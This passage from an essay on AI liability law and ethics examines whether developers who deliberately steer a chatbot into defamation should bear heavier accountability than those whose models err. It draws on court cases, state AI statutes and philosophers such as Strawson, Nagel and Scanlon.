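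The first lawsuit directly challenged liability without intent. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the Justice Department moved to join xAI's case against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, the department's first intervention against a state AI law. The department argued that Colorado violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee by making companies prevent "unintentional disparate impact", and by exempting some discrimination meant to promote diversity. If courts accepted the first argument, the effects would reach far beyond AI, because federal employment law has penalised some unintentional disparate impacts since *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971).

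In the Minnesota case, the department filed a milder statement, warning that heavy state rules could slow the industry but taking no position on suspending the law. Even Texas may defer to federal law. In a signing statement printed with the Legislature's copy of the act, Governor Greg Abbott told state agencies to protect their federal funding if federal law bars states from enforcing AI rules.

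### The dispute over requiring intent

Supporters of intent requirements argue that these rules leave companies room to experiment. In an article published by Mondaq, lawyers at Baker Botts describe the Texas act as an effort to balance innovation with consumer protection. The act's first draft would have imposed sweeping duties like those in the EU's AI Act, but legislators replaced them with bans on specific harmful practices. A developer with no forbidden aim can therefore release a product without first proving that it is safe for everyone.

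Another argument is that laws based on intent give fair notice, because a company knows its own purposes and can tell in advance whether it is breaking the law. Under Minnesota's law, a company may find out only after a user has defeated its safeguards. In July, a guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) objected that a provider could be liable even if it had "tried to stop the use". xAI argues that such liability discourages companies that ban nudification and enforce the ban.

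American free-speech law gives that objection some weight. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made booksellers criminally liable for stocking obscene books they had not read. The Court feared that booksellers would sell only what they had inspected, and that the public would lose access to lawful books too. The company behind an image generator could respond to Minnesota's law similarly, by blocking edits to any photograph of a person. The comparison is imperfect because Minnesota's penalties are civil and because xAI's own system makes the image, while a bookseller does not write the books.

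The strongest argument against requiring intent is that victims and regulators can rarely prove it. Minnesota argues that laws aimed at the users who request the images are not enough, since more than half of the victims don't know who targeted them. If the state had to prove that xAI wanted those users to succeed, most victims would have no remedy against anyone. An intent rule can also reward ignorance, because a company that never tests its chatbot for bias has no damaging results to disclose and, under the Texas act, no purpose to explain.

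Texas partly addresses the last problem by protecting companies from liability for violations they discover through testing. But a company with no forbidden aim isn't liable under the act anyway, so it gains nothing from this protection. The European directive gives developers a stronger reason to test, because they are liable for a dangerous defect whether or not they looked for it.

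## Should deliberate steering carry heavier accountability than error?

The dispute over intent requirements is partly about what accountability is for. When a chatbot falsely calls a shop owner a convicted fraudster, the developer may deserve blame and may also owe the shop owner a remedy. The developer's intent strongly affects how much blame it deserves but has little effect on what it owes.

### Blame, repair and luck

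In his 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson gives the example of someone who treads on another person's hand. The pain may be just as bad whether this happens by accident, during an attempt to help, or out of contempt, but the contempt provokes a resentment that the accident doesn't. Strawson thinks people care deeply about whether others' actions show goodwill, indifference or malice. An excuse such as "He didn't mean to" works by showing that the injury, however painful, was consistent with goodwill.

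A developer that sincerely says "we didn't know" gives the shop owner a reason to resent it less, but the shop is still empty. Intent does affect the loss slightly. Strawson points out that the injury in an insult lies mostly in the attitude behind it, and an owner who learns that an engineer ordered the accusation may also feel humiliated. A court could reasonably award somewhat more for that distress.

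He also describes an "objective attitude", which people take towards a very young child, whom they train or manage but don't resent. That seems the right attitude to take towards a chatbot, but it would be a mistake to extend it to the developer, whose staff can understand and answer a complaint.

Luck complicates blame. In *Moral Luck*, Nagel (1979) imagines a truck driver who hasn't had his brakes checked recently. If he hits and kills a child who runs into the road, he blames himself for the death. If no child appears, he blames himself only slightly for the same negligence. Nagel observes that people seem to judge such cases by multiplying the fault by the seriousness of the outcome. He finds this troubling because the driver can't control where children run. Holding people to account for results resembles strict liability, which he says "may have its legal uses but seems irrational as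 a moral position".

Susan Wolf, in *The Moral of Moral Luck*, accepts that the lucky and unlucky drivers are equally at fault, but thinks a decent person would still take responsibility for the harm they actually caused. Her view helps explain how a company could owe people a remedy for an error without deserving much blame for it.

Critics of tort law think luck makes even the duty to repair unfair. Keating's *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck* retells a story from Waldron's *Moments of Carelessness and Massive Loss* (1995). Two drivers, Fate and Fortune, each glance away from the road at a shop window. Fortune drives on, while Fate hits a motorcyclist, who sues for $5 million. *Accident Law for Egalitarians* objects that tort law allows luck to produce "dissimilar liability for similar wrongs". One answer is that somebody has to bear the loss, and the motorcyclist did even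 less to deserve it than Fate.

The objection is also much weaker against a large developer, because luck matters less at scale. If a careless glance away from the road has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a serious injury, nearly every driver who takes one pays nothing and a few are ruined. A developer whose model gives 10 million answers about private people, each with the same chance of causing serious harm, will harm about 1,000 people, and almost certainly between 900 and 1,100. The damages a careless developer pays will therefore roughly match its carelessness. A small start-up's liability still depends largely on luck, as a driver's does.

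### Does intent make an act wrong, or only worse?

Many philosophers have thought that intent affects whether an act is permissible at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who used it to justify killing in self-defence. The traditional doctrine permits an act with a good and a bad effect under four conditions. The act itself must be acceptable. The agent must not intend the bad effect, and must avoid it if they can achieve the good effect without it. The bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and the good must be important enough to justify the bad. A pilot may therefore be permitted to bomb an arms factory, foreseeing that some civilians will die, but not to kill the same number of civilians to break the enemy's morale.

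A developer that launches a useful chatbot, knowing that it will occasionally defame someone, is more like the pilot who bombs the factory. This does not automatically excuse the harm, because plausible versions of the doctrine, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, also require people to minimise the harm they foresee, even if that requires some sacrifice. A developer that leaves a reported error uncorrected fails this requirement, since it could block the accusation and keep nearly all the chatbot's benefits. It therefore acts wrongly even if nobody there wanted to hurt the owner. Ordering the false statement is wrong under the doctrine for a simpler reason, which is that the falsehood is the developer's aim or its means.

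A general slant is a hard case for the doctrine of double effect because of what philosophers call the problem of closeness. Some harms are so closely tied to what a person intends that calling them side effects sounds evasive. A developer that trains a model to be hostile to a group wants hostile remarks. If the model then invents a criminal conviction for someone in that group, one can describe the invention as an extreme hostile remark or as a separate result the developer didn't want. The doctrine has no agreed method for choosing between these descriptions.

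People's disapproval can also influence whether they judge an act to be intentional. In an experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, participants read about a company chairman who starts a programme to make money and says he doesn't care how it affects the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% said he had harmed it intentionally. When it helped, only 23% said he had helped it intentionally. A jury that dislikes a developer may similarly conclude that an error was deliberate, so the punishment should not depend on the jury's impression alone.

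In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), Scanlon rejects the doctrine of double effect. According to Lillehammer's *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility* (2010), Scanlon thinks the doctrine confuses whether an act is permissible with whether the person decided on it in the right way. On his view, an act's permissibility depends on whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle allowing it. The person's reasons mostly affect what the act means for their relations with others, and so how much others should blame them. Gibbard's *Shoulds and Shouldn’ts* illustrates the distinction with a tyrant who does the right thing by sparing an innocent man from torture, but whom nobody should trust because of it, since he does it purely for publicity.

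On this view, ordering the accusation is wrong because the developer knowingly spreads a damaging falsehood about an innocent person, whether for revenge, profit or amusement. Ignoring the owner's letter is wrong for much the same reason. The two cases differ mainly in how much contempt the developer shows.

Lillehammer objects that some acts are wrong because of their purpose. If someone tells a true but embarrassing story about a friend in front of others, solely to humiliate the friend, that purpose seems enough to explain why the act is wrong. The objection is persuasive in the case of an engineer who adds a line to a system prompt out of spite, even if the line is true. But it makes little difference to the developer's accountability for the false accusation, since Scanlon and Lillehammer would both blame the spiteful engineer more than a careless one.

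### Reasons to treat steering more harshly

The most familiar reason for holding developers more accountable for deliberate steering is that it is more blameworthy than error. Another is that steering is easy to avoid. An engineer can choose not to order a false accusation, and no user loses anything useful, so a court can punish an ordered falsehood severely with little risk of discouraging anything worthwhile. Heavy penalties for errors, by contrast, can push a developer into removing true statements along with false ones. This argument is weaker for a general slant, because developers may legitimately give a model a point of view, and they can't always predict how it will affect what the model says on other subjects.

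Steering also abuses users' trust. Scanlon accepts that intent can affect permissibility when people deal with someone only because they assume certain motives. Lillehammer reports the example of a rich person who is generous to a relative because the relative seems to care about the rich person's health, when the relative really wants the inheritance. Chatbot users are often in the rich person's position, because they consult the product on the assumption that the company is trying to make it accurate. They can allow for ordinary mistakes by checking important answers elsewhere, but planted falsehoods are harder to allow for because users don't know which subjects the company has an interest in distorting. One line in a system prompt can also change the answer for everybody who asks about the shop owner, and each of them will take that answer as impartial.

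One economic argument for heavier accountability is that deliberate steering can be concealed. If a planted falsehood does $800,000 of harm and only one in ten such schemes is discovered, a developer that expects to pay only compensation faces an average bill of $80,000. A court would have to award $8 million in the discovered case for the average bill to match the harm. This argument applies to any hidden harm, including the many errors that go unnoticed. But someone who plants a falsehood usually has a reason to hide it, while a company that made a mistake may announce it.

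### The costs of making intent matter

The more money depends on intent, the more both sides will spend fighting about it, and a large developer can afford to resist for years. If the shop owner can't recover anything without proving intent, the developer's advantage in resources may decide the case.

Unintended harm may also be much larger in total than deliberate harm. Hilbert describes a health-risk algorithm, one of a type applied to about 200 million Americans a year, that gave Black patients less access to extra care than equally sick white patients. Its designers had used past healthcare spending as a measure of medical need. That choice was enough to cause the harm without malice, so a court that looked only for malice would have missed it. Hilbert also cites a meta-analysis of 151 audits in which about 8–10% of algorithmic recommendations were potentially harmful. That figure may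 be too high for algorithms in general, because auditors tend to examine systems they already suspect. Few people would guess that companies deliberately steer nearly that large a share of outputs.

Careless harm is often avoidable too. On a child-safety benchmark that Hilbert cites, scores for resisting emotional grooming and manipulation ranged from 0% for Grok 4 to 90% for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's scores rose from 8% for GPT-4o to 90% for GPT-5.2, then fell to 77% for GPT-5.4. Hilbert concludes that such scores reflect commercial choices. The range shows that developers can do far better than the worst score, although the drop to 77% could have been an accident.

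These figures are a good reason to make careless companies pay for the harm they do, but not to treat a company that lies as if it had only been careless. A country can punish murder more severely than bad driving even if bad driving kills far more people.

### Does liability for knowledge punish testing?

A rule based on knowledge can reward ignorance, as an example with hypothetical figures shows. Suppose a developer can test its model for a tendency to invent crimes. The test costs $1 million and has a 30% chance of revealing a serious defect, which would cost $5 million to fix and cause $20 million of harm if left alone. On average, testing and fixing any defect found would cost $2.5 million and prevent $6 million of harm, so the developer ought to test.

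If a developer is liable only for defects it knew about, a company that cares only about money will skip the test, because it pays nothing for defects it doesn't find. If it must pay for the harm whether or not it knew, skipping the test costs an average of $6 million, so it will run the test. A negligence rule should have the same effect, since a reasonable developer would have tested. But if negligence is so hard to prove that victims succeed only 30% of the time, skipping the test costs an average of $1.8 million and is again cheaper than running it.

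Companies have reason to fear that their own records will be used against them. Mukherjee and Chang cite *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), in which internal cost-benefit analyses helped show what Ford knew about the risks of the Pinto's fuel system. But they argue that avoiding such analyses would not make a company safer, because the law treats sellers as knowing what reasonable testing would have revealed. They also rely on *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which the owners of two tugboats were held liable for failing to fit radios that would have warned of a storm, although few tugboat owners had fitted them. By that reasoning, a developer can't defend itself by pointing out that its rivals don't test either.

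Treating the developer as if it had known is fair when deciding whether it must pay compensation. It is less fair as a basis for punishment, because a company that foolishly never thought of a test has not shown the same contempt as one that read the results and ignored them. The doctrine of wilful blindness covers a case in between, in which the defendant believes that a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a company had copied a competitor's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The Supreme Court held that this could count as knowledge.

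A manager who cancels a bias test after writing "we won't like what it finds" would probably meet that standard, but one who never planned a test would not, because the Court distinguished wilful blindness from recklessness and negligence. The doctrine therefore applies to the most cynical companies but does little about ordinary neglect. It may even encourage a company to avoid writing down its suspicions.

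In the example, a developer that tests and fixes the defect would not be punished for ignoring a known defect. But suppose the only fix would cost $30 million, more than the harm the defect would cause. Leaving the defect in place would then be reasonable, but if a court punished every developer that knowingly did so, this developer would be worse off for having tested. Punishment should therefore require an unreasonable decision as well as knowledge of the defect.

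### Judging people by the risks they create

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) note that many legal rules depend on a mental state that AI programs don't have. If a court looks for intent in the program and finds none, the company behind it may escape liability. They propose two remedies that the law already uses elsewhere. A court can presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it can hold the people who design and use the program to an objective standard, such as reasonable care, whatever they intended. They argue that a company should not be able to lower its duty of care by replacing a human worker with software.

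For defamation, they choose the objective standard. They compare a language model to a badly designed product rather than a reckless journalist, because the model doesn't research a story and then decide to publish it. Its designers would have a duty to choose training material carefully, install filters, test the model thoroughly and update it when new problems emerge. Warning users would not excuse failing to do these things. This approach handles the unforeseen error well, since the owner need only show that a reasonable design would have prevented it. It also covers the reported error, because the error described in the letter is a new problem that requires an update.

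Ayres and Balkin's main argument for dropping subjective standards is weaker. The actual malice rule exists to stop lawsuits from frightening speakers into silence, and they point out that AI programs can't be frightened. But a developer that can owe damages for any careless falsehood about a senator has good reason to make its model avoid discussing senators. They acknowledge that listeners have rights too, but answer that courts don't protect a deliberate defamer just because an audience wants to hear the speech. That answer works for deliberate lies but not for accidental errors, which are the main subject of their proposal.

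The theory also has trouble distinguishing a statement the developer ordered from a mistake. Both breach a duty of reasonable care, so a court that considered only that breach would treat them alike. Ayres and Balkin do consider purpose when the wrongdoer is a user. In their view, someone who writes a prompt to produce defamatory material about a public figure, "whether or not it is true", would be acting with actual malice. The same rule could sensibly apply to an engineer who writes such an instruction into the system prompt, since the engineer is also prompting the model.

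### Tracing layers of human intent

Hilbert takes almost the opposite approach, dividing the human intention behind a system into five layers. Layer 0 is the choice of an objective function, a mathematical statement of what training should achieve. Layer 1 is training, where the developer selects data and rewards certain answers. Layer 2 is deployment, including the system prompt, the intended audience and the safeguards. Layer 3 is the user's own prompt, and layer 4 is the continuing duty to notice and correct harm. At each layer, a court would ask what the party acting there intended, whether its choices caused a foreseeable harm, and what share of responsibility it should bear.

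Hilbert's comparison of a model to a die also covers harm that the maker could have foreseen. Suppose a fair die causes damage if it lands on the same number five times in a row. Hilbert gives the chance as 0.01%, which is roughly right for one specific number (1 in 7,776), but the chance for any number is about 0.08% (1 in 1,296). The maker did not want a streak but could easily have calculated the risk, so Hilbert would ask whether the design was reasonable and whether the maker warned buyers.

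If the die is instead loaded so that a six comes up half the time and each other face a tenth of the time, the chance of a streak rises to about 3.1%, roughly 40 times the risk with the fair die. The maker may never have thought about streaks, but they deliberately created the bias that made them more likely and could have calculated the increase in a minute. The general slant seems to work the same way, and it deserves more blame than the unforeseen error and less than the ordered statement. The developer of a real model can't calculate the increase and has to measure it, which brings back the question of who pays for testing.

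The die comparison is less helpful about warnings. Hilbert suggests that a clear warning could shift responsibility from the maker to the person throwing the die, but in a defamation case the injured person is usually someone else, like the shop owner, who never saw the warning.

A more basic problem is that Hilbert uses "intent" too broadly. If every output traces back to a person's choice of objective, then human intention lies behind both the unforeseen error and the ordered statement, and the word no longer distinguishes them. Hilbert quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that people intend the means they take to their ends. But an invented conviction is a by-product of training a model to predict text or please users, not a means to those goals, so the remark does not show that anyone intended it.

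Hilbert restores the distinction by assigning more responsibility to people whose intentions were more specific and whose harms were more foreseeable. This is close to the familiar ranking of purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. The layers are therefore most useful for showing who made which decision, and less useful for judging how blameworthy each decision was. Hilbert has given expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms and AI, and a theory in which the chain of intention never breaks would help plaintiffs, though that is no reason to reject the argument.

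### Reading fault from the system

Mukherjee and Chang would have courts look for evidence of the makers' fault in the AI system itself. They treat the system's goals as a proxy for its makers' intent, its ability to predict outcomes for their foresight, and its safety design for their care. They call this approach a "permeable" fiction because a court would examine the system to judge the people responsible for it. By contrast, making an AI system a legal person could let those people use it to avoid accountability.

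The framework can separate levels of fault. If a developer wrote a reward function specifically to make a model imitate a competitor's branding, the function is direct evidence of intent. If a developer set a goal of maximising engagement "at all costs" and this led to harmful content, that suggests recklessness or negligence. A statement that the developer ordered the model to make is easy to classify if the prompt containing the order still exists. A general slant is harder to classify because the apparent goal may be an accident of training.

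Mukherjee and Chang go too far when they suggest that a developer that trains a model on data reflecting known risks can't later claim ignorance of them. Language models learn from so much text that their training data mentions nearly every known risk, and no employee has read more than a tiny fraction of it. A court that took the suggestion literally could attribute almost any knowledge to any developer. The argument is stronger for warnings that the system itself generates. If a filter gives the accusation a high risk score and the product displays it anyway, the developer had a usable signal and ignored it. But if such scores regularly become evidence, developers may stop recording them, unless courts treat the lack of a record as a failure of care.

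Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, also avoid giving AI legal personhood. They list factors for deciding when a court should treat a system's conduct as intentional under a particular legal rule. One advantage is that the same conduct could count as intentional when a court enforces a contract but not when it punishes a company. Courts would still have to decide how far a system's apparent purpose is evidence of its developer's.

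### Strict liability and the four scenarios

Strict liability avoids all these inquiries. If the owner proves that the model made a false and damaging statement that caused the loss, the developer pays, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a developer that has taken every reasonable step pays nothing for the errors that remain, so it has no financial reason to ask whether its chatbot should answer questions about private people's criminal records at all. Strict liability gives it that reason by making those errors a cost of offering the service.

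Under the rule, the owner must still show that customers left because of the chatbot, which may be harder than showing carelessness. *Tort Law in a World of Scarce Compensatory Resources* argues that tort law made negligence its default rule, and limited claims for economic loss and emotional distress, partly because money for compensation was scarce. That argument does little to justify sparing the largest AI companies from strict liability, but it is a good reason to worry about how strict liability would affect small ones.

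None of these works discusses the shop owner, so the table below applies their reasoning to the four scenarios.

| Theory | Unforeseen error | Reported error | General slant | Ordered statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ayres and Balkin | Liable if a reasonable design would have prevented it | Liable for failing to update the model | Liable if the choice of training material was careless | Liable, and arguably with actual malice |
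| Hilbert | Least responsibility, depending on foreseeability | More, because the developer knew and failed to correct it | More, because the developer chose the tendency | Most, because the developer chose the words |
| Mukherjee and Chang | Depends mainly on the safety design | Strong evidence of foresight | Evidence of intent towards the tendency | Strong evidence of intent |
| Strict liability | Full compensation | Full compensation | Full compensation | Full compensation |

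All four approaches can make a developer pay for a falsehood it ordered. They differ most over the unforeseen error, where only strict liability guarantees compensation. They also leave it uncertain which of the two middle cases is worse, the reported error or the deliberate slant. A developer that ignores the owner's letter knows more about the particular falsehood, while one that creates the slant is more deliberately involved in causing it. The reported error seems worse if the developer could easily have blocked the accusation, because by then it knew exactly whom it was hurting.

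### Paying for harm, punishing purpose

A mixed rule would consider intent when setting punishment but not when setting compensation. If the owner lost $80,000 in trade, the developer would pay $80,000 in all four scenarios, apart from any difference in the owner's distress. It would pay nothing more for the unforeseen error. It would face a penalty for the reported error if someone with the power to act had read the letter and unreasonably left the accusation in place. It would face a penalty for the slant only if it had consciously ignored the risk of false accusations. The ordered statement would bring the heaviest penalty.

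This rule answers several of the objections to making intent matter. The owner can recover the $80,000 without searching the developer's messages, and the court can reserve that search for cases with some sign of steering. A developer gains nothing by avoiding tests, because it pays for the harm anyway. Careless companies pay for the harm their carelessness causes, however large the total. The rule also fits Waldron's observation that compensating victims is central to tort law and at most a secondary aim of criminal law.

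*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) proposes a related division for crimes that AI agents commit. Users would be strictly liable for commonly known risks, and those who knowingly bypassed an agent's safeguards would commit offences based on intent. Developers would face strict liability offences for public harm, which would punish some companies without proof of fault. This is harsher than the mixed rule and harder to justify, since the main reason for ignoring intent is to compensate victims.

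The greatest weakness of the mixed rule is its effect on speech. A developer that must pay for every false statement will suppress many true ones. In the United States, the First Amendment also rules out liability without fault for defamation on matters of public concern, and Starbuck, as a public figure, could not benefit from the mixed rule. A weaker version would start from negligence but presume that the product was defective, leaving the developer to prove that it had taken care. Hilbert recommends such a presumption because outsiders can't see inside a model. Ayres and Balkin cite a similar 2023 financial bill, with strict liability for violations of securities law unless the defendant had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. Even a presumption of defect might fail in a defamation case. In *Philadelphia Newspapers v. Hepps* (1986), the Supreme Court refused to make a newspaper prove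 that its statements on a matter of public concern were true, and it might also refuse to make a developer prove that it was careful.

A compensation fund would avoid some of these problems. Hilbert points to the American vaccine fund, which collects a tax on each dose. About 60% of its awards come through settlements in which the government doesn't find that the vaccine caused the injury. A small charge per user could support a similar fund for people whom chatbots defame. One risky answer wouldn't raise the charge, so developers would have less reason to suppress true statements, but also less reason to prevent false ones.

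Money from a fund would not clear the owner's name either. For most victims of defamation, the most valuable remedy is a correction, in which the developer blocks the accusation and, where it can, tells the people who received it that it was false. The owner is entitled to a correction whether the developer ordered the accusation or the model made it by mistake. A correction also costs far less than damages, so requiring one should put less pressure on developers to suppress true statements, at least when a court record can settle the facts.

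Suppose an engineer adds the accusation to the system prompt, but a colleague deletes it before anybody asks about the shop. The engineer is as much to blame as one whose edit went unnoticed, because the only difference between them is luck. But the owner has lost nothing and has no claim for damages, so a private lawsuit can't impose the penalty. If society wants to punish attempts to steer a model into lying about people, a regulator or prosecutor would have to do it.
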